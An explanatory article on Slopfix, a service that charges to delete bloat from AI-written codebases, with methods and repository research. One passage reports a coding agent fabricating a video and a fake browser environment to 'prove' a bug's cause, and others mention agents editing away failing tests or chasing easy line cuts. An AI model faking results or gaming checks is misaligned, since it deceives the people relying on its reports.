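# Slopfix and the paid removal of AI-generated code bloat

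## What Slopfix offers

Slopfix is a small software business that shrinks programs written largely by artificial intelligence. Its three engineers spend a week shortening a client's source code without changing what the application does. They charge $10,000 if they delete the agreed number of lines, and proportionally less if they delete fewer. They do much of the work with coding agents, the same kind of AI system that wrote the surplus code. These agents read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input.

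The founder, who posts as zie1ony, launched the service in July 2026 with a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, writing that "we get paid to delete code". On 8 July, Tom's Hardware's *'Slopfix' software team charges $10,000 a week to delete AI-generated code bloat* (2026) set out the terms for a wider audience. A week later, Cawley (2026) covered the offer for the technology site TechRadar in *This software team will charge you $10,000 a week*.

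The team's name plays on "slop", a word whose meaning is not quite settled. The programmer Simon Willison, in *40 posts tagged “slop”*, uses it only for AI-generated content that nobody requested or reviewed. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, use it for low-quality AI-generated content in general, which they find in code, documentation, bug reports and pull requests (changes that one programmer proposes and another must approve). Their evidence is 1,154 posts by developers from 15 threads on Reddit and Hacker News, so Slopfix launched on a site where people had been arguing about the problem for some time.

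The three engineers have no connection to another business called slopfix, which repairs faltering projects rather than shortening their code. That business, founded by a developer called Igor, usually charges a fixed price of $30 to $100, with a 20% deposit and a full refund if the repair fails.

### Why there is something to delete

Much of this code comes from vibe coding, which Mims (2026), in *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, describes as creating software by telling AI tools in plain English what to build. Users usually accept the code largely unread. In the same article, two engineers who built the core of OpenClaw, a very popular AI agent, warn that such AI tools are flooding the world with bad and possibly dangerous code.

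Slopfix deals with a narrower problem, code bloat, which is code that a programmer could remove or merge without changing what the program does for its users. Bloated code can still be correct. For example, an application might contain four functions that all format a date correctly, and its users wouldn't notice. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, an essay from the software company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) points out that formally correct code can still introduce duplicates and needless abstractions, and that adding one more feature to a vibe-coded project sometimes makes the number of lines explode. Sebastian's explanation is that correctness is easy to check with hidden tests, which provide a clear reward signal, whereas judging whether code is sloppy often takes human intuition and taste.

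The problems appear later as technical debt, the extra work caused by code that meets today's need but is hard to change. To introduce a new date format in the application above, a programmer must find and change four functions, and if they miss one, the program will show two formats at once. According to Tom's Hardware, such trouble starts several months into a project, when the code no longer fits in an agent's immediate memory and the agent starts duplicating code the project already contains.

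Companies have long charged to clean up this kind of debt. Tom's Hardware describes consultancies that fixed outsourced code, then cloud migrations, then crypto integrations. Slashdot's *The Software Engineers Paid To Fix Vibe Coded Messes* shows that established firms were already advertising to vibe coders by September 2025. Slopfix's unit of payment is more unusual.

### The terms

A job begins with a free analysis of the client's repository, which stores the codebase and its history. If the engineers conclude that they cannot reduce the code much, they decline the job, which saves them a week's work on code that is already lean.

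If they go ahead, the two sides settle a reduction target, the number of lines to remove, before work starts. The headlines speak of "$10,000 a week", which sounds like an hourly rate writ large, with a bill that grows until somebody calls a halt. In fact the $10,000 is the price of hitting the target, and the engagement lasts one week. Below the target the client pays in proportion to the part of it that the team achieved:

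payment = $10,000 × (lines removed ÷ lines in the target)

Slopfix gives the example of a project reduced from 100,000 lines to 35,000, which makes the target 65,000 lines. If the team removes all of them, it earns $10,000, or a little over 15 cents a line. It earns $8,000 if it removes 52,000 lines, four fifths of the target, and $4,000 if it removes 26,000. Because the full price is fixed, a smaller target raises the price per line. With a target of 20,000 lines, the client would pay 50 cents for each line removed. The bill therefore depends as much on the choice of target as on the week's work, and each side has its own reasons to want the target higher or lower.

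Slopfix counts only non-comment lines, which leaves out blank lines and the notes that programmers write for one another and the computer ignores. Otherwise a team could earn money by deleting every explanation in the code, which would leave the program just as complicated and much harder to read. According to Cawley, Slopfix also rules out code golf, the pastime of writing a program in as few characters as possible. Folding ten plain lines into one dense line cuts the count by nine but leaves the logic unchanged. Counting comments is mechanical, but the boundary between sensible condensing and golf is partly a matter of taste, so the client has to rely on the engineers' good faith on this point or read the result.

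All of Slopfix's work is supposed to be refactoring, which Akbik's *Refactoring a Codebase You Don't Understand* defines as changing how code is organised without changing what it does. When a change breaks something that worked before, the failure is called a regression. Slopfix offers two protections against regressions.

Slopfix's package includes a behaviour inventory. Before changing any code, the engineers list what the application does, screen by screen and endpoint by endpoint (an endpoint is an address at which a program answers requests from other programs). The list serves as a checklist after the code is cut. It may well be the most useful part of the package for a vibe coder, who may never have had a written account of what the software does. Without one, nobody can check whether the software still has "the same functionality". The inventory covers only what the engineers notice.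 It will include a button that exports a spreadsheet, but it is less certain to include what happens when the disk fills up during the export, and code for rare cases like that can look very much like surplus.

The other is a two-week warranty on components that worked before the engineers arrived, so it covers regressions but not bugs the application already had. Two weeks is long enough to expose a broken login page, but it is short for a monthly job such as invoicing and far too short for a year-end report.

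At the end the client keeps the smaller codebase, the inventory and a set of guardrails, which are files and automatic checks left in the repository to slow new bloat. Tom's Hardware lists three sorts:

- a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic;
- lint rules, which flag suspect patterns in code without running it;
- CI checks (the letters stand for continuous integration), which run automatically whenever somebody submits a change.

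These guardrails may have limited effect. Material on Claude Code from the site rfxn suggests telling the agent not to add features or make improvements beyond what the user asked for, an instruction that would fit well in a CLAUDE.md file. But rfxn also describes a codebase where people use four AI tools, each with its own rules, and a file written for one agent may do little to restrain the other three. Automatic checks can also miss serious errors. In one of rfxn's examples, a short script validates a file path and is meant to call an error handler if validation fails. The script declares a local variable and stores the validation result in it on the same line. In that scripting language, the declaration counts as a success and overwrites the failure, so the error handler can never run. The script still passed its syntax check, lint rules, unit tests and integration tests, then silently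 lost data in production. Such guardrails can limit some kinds of clutter, but they are less reliable for confirming that an application still behaves as it did.

### The agent on its leash

Slopfix openly uses Claude Code. The team describes its agents as a source of power kept "on a very short leash", and Cawley quotes the team as saying, more bluntly, that "the agent doesn't get a vote". By the team's account, the agents find redundant code and collapse it, while the engineers decide what should be removed.

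Slopfix's three engineers need AI agents because of the volume of code. Removing 65,000 lines in a five-day week means 13,000 lines a day, or more than 4,300 per engineer, and they also have to write an inventory. Nobody can carefully read and rewrite code at that pace. The engineers can't consider each deleted line separately, but they could control the agents by judging broader decisions, such as which of six modules that do the same job to keep. One such decision may remove thousands of lines. Safety depends most on how closely the engineers then check the agent's changes, and Slopfix doesn't specify this in its slogans.

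A client with a Claude Code subscription might reasonably wonder why the job should cost $10,000. Akbik's essay for people who have built software they do not understand suggests an answer. Akbik advises them not to tell the agent that the codebase is messy and ask it to make everything clean and modular. The agent, he warns, will rename things, merge some files and split others, and return a project that looks tidier but behaves differently in ways that neither the user nor the agent can see. On that view, Slopfix is selling a record of what the software does, made in advance, and the judgement of three people who can tell a harmless merger from a harmful one. Only finished jobs could show whether they exercise that judgement well.

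### Where the 65% comes from

Tom's Hardware reports in its headline that the team trims repositories "by up to 65%", and Cawley gives the same figure. It comes from the stated example of reducing 100,000 lines to 35,000. The Tom's Hardware article gives no other case, so the figure is based on one example, not an average or range of outcomes.

Neither article names a client or reports results from paid work, such as before-and-after counts or the number of regressions found during a warranty period. The example may come from a real project or may just be a convenient round number. Even a real example would be weak evidence about the next codebase, because the free analysis lets the engineers turn down unpromising work, and any results they publish later will come from repositories they chose for having a lot to remove. Because the advertisement says "up to", a client whose code shrank by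 a fifth would have no grounds to call it false, though under the payment rule that client would pay less if the agreed target had been 65%.

TechRadar makes a plainer error in its headline, where it says the team removes "all AI-generated code" from a customer's systems. Slopfix's own example leaves 35,000 lines of an AI-generated project in place. Under its terms, a redundant function counts towards the target whether a person or an agent wrote it. And since agents do the merging, some of the code in the finished product will be newly AI-generated. The article's summary, which describes using agents to "trim fat", is closer to the truth.

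### Reception

The press treated the launch mostly as a joke, though one with a serious business behind it. Tom's Hardware called Slopfix a software house "(if you can call it that)" and emphasized the irony of using AI to clean up after AI. One of its readers imagined a job interview in which a bad manager asks how many lines of code the candidate has written, and the candidate answers with a negative number. Another reader took the offer more seriously, reasoning that some people know how to get efficient code out of AI, others do not, and those who do had seen a business opportunity.

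The sharpest criticism concerned Slopfix's own landing page. According to Tom's Hardware, anyone who has spent time online recently will recognise its marketing copy as the kind of AI slop the company promises to remove. This is an untested judgement of style, and the copy would not count as slop under every definition. If the engineers had an AI draft the page and then read and approved it, it would not meet Willison's condition that nobody reviewed the text. It might still meet the looser standard of Baltes and colleagues, for whom low quality is enough. Weak marketing copy does not prove that the team cannot merge duplicate functions, but it is awkward for a company whose pitch is that it looks closely at what its agents produce. Tom's Hardware prints no reply from the founder, whose quoted remarks from the launch thread are about the payment terms.

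A more serious objection in the same article is that Slopfix cleans up agents' code with the same class of agent that wrote it. The strength of this objection depends on what caused the bloat. If it built up because nobody asked the agents to reuse existing code and nobody read what they wrote, the same tools could plausibly reverse it under closer direction, as the reader with the theory about know-how suggested. If agents are poor at recognising redundancy in a large codebase, closer direction will help less, and the engineers will have to find more of the surplus themselves within their single week. Sebastian's September 2026 essay leans towards the second explanation. Responding to people who trust their agents to cope with a codebase that grows by millions of lines a month, Sebastian argues that agents cannot really deal with the slop either.

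## How a codebase can be cut by two thirds

Slopfix has described the inventory that begins a job and the guardrails that end it in more detail than the deletion in between. But programmers have an established routine for changing code they do not understand, and in 2026 several of them published versions of it for AI-written projects. They list what the application does and turn as much of the list as they can into automated tests. Then they look for removable code, delete it in small steps and rerun the tests after each one. Finally, they install checks that make new bloat harder to add.

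### Recording what the program does

A list arranged by screen and endpoint suits Slopfix's market. Web applications make up 96.17% of the sample in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). People and other programs use a web application almost entirely through its screens and endpoints, so a careful list can cover most of what they would notice.

Some evidence supports writing the list before anyone touches the code. *FlowCheck* (2026) had three AI systems each build four small applications, including a shop and an image gallery, in four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a refactoring and a changed feature. The researchers wrote down their expectations beforehand and checked the code by hand after every stage. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. Because that total covers all four stages, it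 is better evidence that a prior list catches breakage than that refactoring causes it.

If the engineers work through the list in steps of about 300 lines, removing 65,000 lines in a week takes more than 200 steps. That is too many to click through every screen after each one, so they need tests, small programs that run parts of the application and compare the results with recorded ones.

The right kind of test for this job is a characterization test, which records what the code does today, right or wrong. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, gives the example of an old discount function that nobody fully understands. A programmer calls it with a price of 100 and a discount of 10% and gets 90, then with a price of 50 and a discount of 200% and gets 0. Both answers go into the test. The shop's owner might prefer an error message to giving an item away when somebody types 200%, but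 that can be decided later. Lee (2026), in *Clean Up Your Vibe-Coded Codebase Without Breaking It*, wants a cleanup to preserve even the bugs, and has the agent list any it finds in a notes file instead of fixing them. If an engineer fixes bugs and moves code at the same time, a changed result could be either a fix or an accident.

Vibe-coded projects usually have no tests, according to Lee, so when a cleanup alters something, nothing visibly fails, and the owner may learn of it a week later from a user's email. The tests are probably missing because people who build software by describing it judge the result by opening it, and tests don't change what they see.

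Asking an agent to write tests does not solve the problem either. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports that people who care about testing rate the tests models write by default between worthless and marginally useful. It quotes a compiler engineer who describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". For a cleanup, their main weakness is coverage. A model can easily record what the discount function returns for 10%, but it may not test 200%.

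Luu prefers randomised testing, in which a program generates many inputs and looks for failures, and has found that it usually catches more bugs than asking a model to look for them. It suits a cleanup especially well because the old program can supply the expected answers. The engineers can run both versions on the same random inputs and investigate every difference. They would still have to direct the work, because the random-test generators that models write unaided also miss basic cases.

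They should also run the tests themselves. When Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to prove which change had introduced a bug, it produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

Tessl's *Remove AI Slops Skill*, a set of cleanup instructions for agents, requires regression tests to pass before the agent removes any code, and adds that a checklist alone does not make the cleanup safe. Slopfix's inventory would not meet that standard by itself. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Cawley mentions whether the team also writes tests, which is probably the most useful question a prospective client could ask.

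### Small steps, in a sensible order

Like Akbik, Lee warns against asking an agent to reorganise a whole codebase at once. The agent may change the code's behaviour as it tidies. It may also stop halfway, leaving some files pointing to a function's new location and others to its old one. Lee recommends working in phases and saving the code after each, so that the owner can undo one phase without losing the rest.

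Small steps also make faults easier to find. If a test fails after a 300-line change, the cause is almost certainly in those 300 lines. *When AI Writes More Code, Safety Becomes the Bottleneck* (Gopalsamy, 2026) recommends small, reversible changes, each with passing tests and a plan for undoing it. Its suggested policy forbids large rewrites across several modules in a single pull request without explicit approval, and allows weeks for changes to a system's overall structure. A one-week engagement is hard to reconcile with that timetable. Slopfix could have agents make small changes quickly, but the engineers would then have less time to review each one.

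The fullest public account of such a cut comes from a smaller project. In *Debloating The AI-Grown Codebase*, Saplin describes a weekend spent shrinking a media player that agents had written entirely. Saplin told Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce the line count and hoped to leave it alone, but it kept stopping to ask questions. Saplin came to think these interruptions had saved the project, because between questions the model drifted towards easy reductions such as deleting comments.

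Saplin turned the lessons into a fixed order of work. The first step is to remove dead code, followed by subsystems that do nothing, testing tools left among the shipped code, and duplication. Riskier rewrites come later, and replacing code with libraries comes last. Deleting before merging makes sense because it avoids the work of combining two copies of a function that is never called.

### Dead code

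Dead code is code that the program never uses. To find it, a tool starts from each place where the program can begin, follows every function call, and lists the code it never reaches. Searching the text for a function's name is less reliable because an unused function's name may still appear in a comment or in its own test.

GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent that does this daily in one of the company's repositories. On its hundredth run, it found a function that the working code no longer called. It deleted the function and its test, and changed another test that still relied on the function. It then compiled the program, ran a tool that checks for suspicious code, and submitted the change for a person to review, all in 11.4 minutes. Of the five runs that week, GitHub classed two as normal, one as risky and one as a failure, and the fifth was still in progress. The routine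 is careful, but this run removed only one function, far less than thousands of lines a day.

The main danger is code that looks unreachable but isn't. A program may build a function's name while running and then call it, a framework may load a page because of its file name, or a payment company's server may call an endpoint that nothing in the project refers to. GitHub's agent works on Go, a language whose compiler catches most missing functions. Vibe-coded applications more often use JavaScript, where a wrong deletion may go unnoticed until somebody triggers the missing code. An engineer can log each call to a suspect function, but a week of logs will not catch a report that runs once a year.

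Reachability tools miss useless code that still runs. Saplin found a placeholder subsystem that did nothing useful, although it was connected to the data storage, the screens and the device's own software. A reachability tool would count it as live, so a person has to ask what it is for.

### Copied code

A code clone is a piece of code that repeats another, either in its text or only in what it does. Researchers sort clones into four types:

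- **Type 1** clones are identical apart from spacing and comments.
- **Type 2** clones also differ in names and fixed values, so that one copy has "customer" where the other has "invoice".
- **Type 3** clones have had lines added, removed or changed since somebody copied them.
- **Type 4** clones do the same job in differently written code, such as two functions that sort a list by different methods.

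A tool can find Type 1 by comparing text, and Type 2 by first replacing every name and value with a neutral marker. To find Type 3, it must accept partial matches, and looser matching raises more false alarms. Comparing text cannot find Type 4. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tend to produce Type 4, whereas people more often copy and paste, which yields Types 1 and 2.

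To look for Type 4 clones, Huang and colleagues used a model that converts each function into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. They compared every function a pull request added with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

redundancy of a pull request = max cos(v(f), v(g)), over all new functions f and existing functions g

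Here v(f) is the embedding of f, and the cosine approaches 1 as two embeddings become more alike. The researchers first excluded functions that a programmer had only moved or renamed. In the one project where they ran this comparison, agents' pull requests scored nearly twice as high on average as people's. But a high score is only a reason to inspect a pair. Two functions that calculate sales tax for different countries may have very similar embeddings, and merging them carelessly would be an expensive mistake.

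Merging itself is simple when the copies are close. Suppose an application has five 40-line functions that export different tables to a spreadsheet:

```
Before
  exportCustomers()    40 lines
  exportInvoices()     40 lines
  exportOrders()       40 lines
  exportProducts()     40 lines
  exportSuppliers()    40 lines       total 200

After
  exportTable(table, columns, fileName)    45 lines
  five calls to exportTable, 3 lines each  15 lines       total 60
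```

The shared function takes the table, its columns and the file name as parameters, which adds five lines. Merging the copies removes 140 of the project's 200 lines, or 70%. The reduction is smaller with fewer copies, and merging two cuts 80 lines to 51, or 36%.

Merging duplicate functions can go wrong when one copy differs for a reason. If exportInvoices leaves out cancelled invoices and the other four functions have no such rule, a merged function based on those four will start exporting cancelled invoices. A programmer can preserve the difference with another parameter, but after six or seven of those the shared function may be harder to follow than the copies were. It would still count as an improvement by line count, because it would be shorter than the copies combined.

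### Libraries and error handling

A library is a ready-made package of code that many projects use, for instance to handle dates or keep logs. Agents often write this kind of code from scratch. Saplin replaced a custom logging system with an established library, and noticed that Claude kept to a very basic way of managing the application's data when better packages existed. Spotting where a library could replace custom code depends mostly on experience. A clone detector won't flag a hand-written date parser that appears only once, but an engineer who has used a good date library will recognise it at once.

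The library may behave differently in unusual cases, such as a date with no time zone or a price that ends in half a cent. The owner also takes on a dependency that needs updates and may have security flaws. Some of the lines have moved into somebody else's package, which matters when a client pays by the line.

Redundant error handling is harder to judge. *rmslop* (skills.sh, 2026), a short cleanup prompt for agents, tells them to remove defensive checks and try/catch blocks that are abnormal for that part of the codebase, especially where other code has already validated the data. A try/catch block attempts an operation and specifies what to do if it fails. If a form rejects malformed email addresses, later functions probably don't need to check the address again. Some of this clutter appears because agents under pressure to fix an error sometimes wrap everything in try/catch without fixing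 the cause, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University.

A lint rule can find catch blocks that are empty or merely pass the error along. But to show that a check is redundant, an engineer must trace every route by which data reaches it. If old records can enter through an import tool that skips the form, the fourth check may be the only one that stops them. Removing a catch block can also expose a fault it had been hiding, so that a screen that used to show stale data now crashes. An agent session log on Entire lists things to look for after such deletions: a removed guard, a dropped error path, narrower validation, or a deleted test that covered a real case. Ordinary use rarely triggers these paths, so a test suite made up of normal logins and orders could pass with all of them broken.

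### An illustration of the 65,000 lines

Slopfix has not published a breakdown of its example. The figures below are invented to show what a cut from 100,000 lines to 35,000 might consist of. Each line counts once, so duplicate code that is also unused appears only under dead code.

| Source of saving | Lines removed | Lines left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting size | – | 100,000 |
| Merging clones | 24,000 | 76,000 |
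| Replacing hand-written code with libraries | 15,000 | 61,000 |
| Deleting dead code | 14,000 | 47,000 |
| Removing redundant error handling | 8,000 | 39,000 |
| Deleting unused scaffolding | 4,000 | 35,000 |

Scaffolding here means the sample pages, templates and settings that a project generator creates at the start and nobody later needs.

The team could hardly reach the target by merging copies alone. To cut 100,000 lines to 35,000 that way, each line would have to appear about 2.9 times on average, even before counting the parameters and calls that merging adds. At the rates in the spreadsheet example, a codebase made entirely of groups of four near-copies would shrink by 64%, just short of the target. A real project also contains plenty of code that has no copies because nothing else does the same job.

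The clone figure in the table is more believable, though still high. If every merger saved 70%, the team would need about 34,000 lines of near-copies to remove 24,000. Adding the 8,000 lines of error handling gives 42,000 lines of repetitive or needless code, or 42% of the project. Sebastian reports a comparable measure, the share of lines that a tool flags as verbose or cloned. It averaged 33% in code that agents wrote for a benchmark called SlopCodeBench and 15% in established repositories, and it reached 40% in some of Sebastian's own vibe-coded projects. The imagined client's codebase is slightly worse than those projects, and the table still includes another 33,000 lines of cuts from libraries, dead code and scaffolding.

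Saplin's media player shrank from 19,772 lines to 13,509, a reduction of 31.7%, and all 335 tests passed afterwards. Part of the saving came from moving a debugging tool out of the shipped code, so those lines may still exist elsewhere. Saplin also had to keep the generated files that the app needs to run on each type of device. The project had tests and documentation from early on, and a more neglected one might have more code that could be removed. Still, a 31.7% cut to a 100,000-line project would remove 31,700 lines, less than half of Slopfix's 65,000-line target.

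Most vibe-coded projects are also much smaller than the one in the example. Of the repositories sampled in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, 95.62% had more than 5,000 lines but only 34.32% had more than 10,000. Cutting a 9,000-line application by two thirds would remove 6,000 lines, about as many as Saplin removed in a weekend.

### How the guardrails work

Suppose the engineers have merged four date formatters into one, called formatDate, and want to keep anyone from adding another. They can write an instruction to use formatDate in CLAUDE.md, turn it into a lint rule, or have an automatic check reject changes that don't follow it.

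An instruction in CLAUDE.md can express almost anything, including "reuse existing functions", but it can't force the agent to comply. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that an agent copies such a file into its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there. The agent then processes the instruction along with the user's request and all the code it has read. The instruction makes some outputs more likely, but nothing happens if the agent ignores it.

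McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how often that happens with a rule too simple to misunderstand. The rule, placed in Claude Code's configuration file, was to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. In 1,650 sessions across several models and set-ups, no function had the comment when the file was absent. In the main comparison of file lengths, between 60% and 68% of functions had it when the file was present, and a 500-line file did about as well as a 25-line one. Compliance fell to 45.1% when the task was to refactor a sidebar, the only task that mainly changed existing code. One task can't show that refactoring caused the drop, but the result is a concern for cleanups, which also change existing code. Compliance also tended to become less likely as a session went on, though McMillan noticed this during the analysis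 and had not set out to test it. A newer model, Opus 4.7, reached about 82% on a later version of Claude Code, so the figures may improve.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports more positive results, finding that agents follow the instructions in these files well. The results may differ because the paper measured whether agents ran more tests and used the project's own tools, which they did, whereas McMillan checked every function. The paper also found that descriptions of the codebase's layout did not help. Studies surveyed in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) suggest that prohibitions, such as an order not to refactor unrelated code, help most, and that owners rarely delete old instructions. A good CLAUDE.md would therefore be a short list of commands and prohibitions, and somebody would have to delete outdated instructions.

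A lint rule is narrower and gives the same result every time. The engineers could have it flag any use of the language's built-in date formatting outside the file that contains formatDate. They could also limit the length of functions or forbid empty catch blocks. But the date rule matches patterns, so it would miss code in which an agent assembled a date from the day, month and year.

A CI check can run the rule on every change together with the project's tests, which freeCodeCamp's sample configuration already covers, and the owner can add a clone detector and a search for dead code. If the owner sets the repository to reject any change that fails, the agent has to follow the rule. The owner must also keep the agent from changing the check, since an agent that can edit the tests can remove a failing one. In *Slop-Mop*, scienceisneato describes moving quality rules from the prompt into checks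 that code must pass before entering the shared codebase, and then having to block the one remaining way around them.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) converted written instructions into programs that check an agent's commands and code. On 300 repair tasks from 12 repositories, agents complied with 67.0% of constraints when they had only the text and 88.3% when the programs also reported violations to them. Compliance was 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work instead. The programs could block a forbidden command, find a banned coding pattern, or detect a file in the wrong folder. For rules that depend on what code is meant to do, Sharma used a language model as the judge and limited it to warnings because it might be wrong. A ban on rewriting existing logic in different code falls into this category, so the guardrails are weakest against Type 4 clones, the kind agents are most inclined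 to write.

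## What repository records show about AI-era code

The invented breakdown of Slopfix's example assumed that 42% of the client's code was repetitive or needless. Researchers can check how common such code is in real repositories, which store every commit (a saved set of changes with a date and an author's name). They can count how often people copied, moved or deleted lines in these commits, and compare the years before and after AI tools arrived.

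### More copying, less tidying

Tom's Hardware supported its account of Slopfix with figures from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. GitClear produced them with GitKraken, which makes tools for developers. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), the two companies analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found that AI-assisted commits now make up a quarter of the total. Five of their measures bear on Slopfix's business:

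| Measure | What GitClear counts | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---:|
| Duplication | Repeated runs of five or more meaningful lines | +81% |
| Moved code | Lines that a commit takes from one place and puts in another | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates to, or removals of, code last touched over 12 months ago | −74% |
| Error masking | Density of code that suppresses errors | +47% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |

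Moved code is a rough stand-in for refactoring. A programmer who merges two date formatters will usually move lines from one file into a shared one, and GitClear can see that in the commit. But a programmer can also improve a great deal of code by renaming things without moving a line. Error masking covers catch blocks, placeholder methods, and operators that let a program continue silently when a value is missing. A count of these doesn't distinguish necessary checks from needless ones. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, tells LeadDev that maintainers eventually have to work out which is which.

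Tom's Hardware quotes a steeper fall in refactoring, from 21% of changed lines in 2022 to below 4% so far in 2026. That is a drop of more than 80%, compared with 70% in the table, probably because the starting years differ. If a 70% fall since 2023 leaves just under 4%, the 2023 share was about 13%, already more than a third below the 2022 level. Figures from GitClear's previous edition are consistent with this. Bowley, in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, gives a 2024 share below 10% after a 44% drop in one year, and a 44% drop from 13% would leave a little over 7%.

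The share fell from roughly 21% to 13% to 7%, and then to just under 4% two years later. Most of the decline came before coding agents were in wide use. The early part may be due to simpler AI tools that complete a line or a function, or to something other than AI. Millions of developers already had an AI assistant by 2023, so it is an odd year to treat as "pre-AI", as LeadDev does.

A share can also fall because the total has grown. Suppose programmers in 2022 moved 21 of every 100 lines they changed. If they still move 21 lines but agents have pushed the total to 525, the share drops to 4% even though the amount of tidying is the same. Growth of that order is plausible. Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier. Commit counts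 don't measure lines changed, and GitClear's sample is not all of GitHub, but growth in other changes may well explain part of the fall in refactoring's share. This is still a problem for codebase owners, because the same amount of tidying now has to serve much more new code.

The fall in legacy refactoring has a similar alternative explanation. When a company starts many new projects, a smaller share of its code is over a year old, so its programmers will change old code less often even if they maintain it as well as before.

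GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings, since companies worried about their code are more likely to pay to have it measured. Its figures have shown similar trends for years. GitClear (2024) covered 153 million changed lines, and GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covered 211 million and found more copied lines than moved ones for the first time. But the company also reports findings that are less helpful to its sales. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication had not increased as much this time and that churn, the rewriting or deleting of recently written code, had risen only somewhat.

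### What reviewers let through

GitClear looks for repeated lines, so it finds pasted code but would miss two functions that do the same job with different code. Agents tend to write this second kind of duplicate. Huang and colleagues used their embedding comparison to look for it in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents. Redundancy scores averaged 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, out of a maximum of 1.

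The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are low. Agents scored higher mainly in the middle of the range, between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may be related without being interchangeable. The method also keeps only the highest score in each pull request, so a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a high score than one that adds two. The result supports the idea that agents reuse less existing code, but it doesn't measure how many of the functions an engineer could remove.

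Huang and colleagues also examined 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. On average, agents and people each added around 23 or 24 lines, but people removed 25.5 lines and agents removed 16.6. This would be consistent with people cleaning up code as they work and agents not doing so, though the paper does not mark the difference in removals as statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues ran the review comments through a model that classifies emotions and found that agents' pull requests drew less anger and disgust than people's, and more neutral comments. They suspect that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less careful. Reviewers may also be less inclined to get angry at a machine. The classifier was trained on general English, and a reviewer can reject duplicate code in neutral language.

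Reviewers may also have less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

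The company's pull request volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing pull requests grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

None of this produced a visible drop in quality. Programmers did not undo merged changes more often than before, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These measures are poorly suited to detecting bloat, though, because a fourth date formatter that works correctly gives nobody a reason to undo or fix it. He et al. caution that their measures miss maintainability. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, but the records do not show how much of that growth was new products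 and how much was surplus.

This company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its AI spending, but the shortage of reviewers appears elsewhere too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, including coding activity and calendar entries, at 718 firms and also found that coding agents create a bottleneck in review. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended in requests for changes. The increase in requests for changes is mildly reassuring, because it means that reviewers at many firms are still objecting to code they find inadequate.

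### What happens to agents' files later

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) examined whether agent-written code needs the repeated repairs that the word "slop" might suggest. From 100 popular repositories, they took 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same projects over the same period, then followed each file for at least six months.

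In the first month, files written by AI agents received about half as many commits as files written by people, and the gap narrowed only from the fourth month. Commits to the agents' files also changed a smaller fraction of each file. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively. Human developers made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files.

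This result challenges the case for paid cleanup more than any other and deserves some weight, but it doesn't fully establish that the code is easy to maintain. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid a file because they find it hard to understand, or because the working program hardly uses it. By this measure, a file of dead code would appear to need very little maintenance.

The labels are also imperfect. The researchers identified an agent's files by the account that committed them, so AI-generated files that developers committed under their own names would count as human. An automatic classifier sorted the commits into types such as fixes and features with a precision of about 78%, which makes differences of five or six percentage points rather uncertain. The projects had more than 100 GitHub stars, and somebody had at least the opportunity to review the agent's work,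 whereas Slopfix's typical client may have had no reviewer.

### Small projects, old projects and company systems

The size of a project seems to matter. Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI’s Hidden Cost*, analysed 1,091 open-source Python repositories with an interrupted time series. In its usual form, this method fits one line to the years before some date T and allows the line to jump or bend afterwards:

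debt at time t = a + b·t + c·after + d·(t − T)·after

Here "after" is 0 before the date and 1 from then on. The number b is the growth rate before the date, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in the growth rate. A positive d means debt is building up faster than before.

After generative AI spread, code debt grew faster in small and medium projects but stayed stable in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt (roughly, trouble in how the main parts of a system depend on one another) fell faster than before, while design debt rose. An average over all 1,091 projects would have hidden most of these differences. The result is encouraging for Slopfix in one respect, because vibe-coded projects are mostly small. But faster growth in debt doesn't necessarily mean there are more lines to delete, since fixing some kinds of debt may require adding code.

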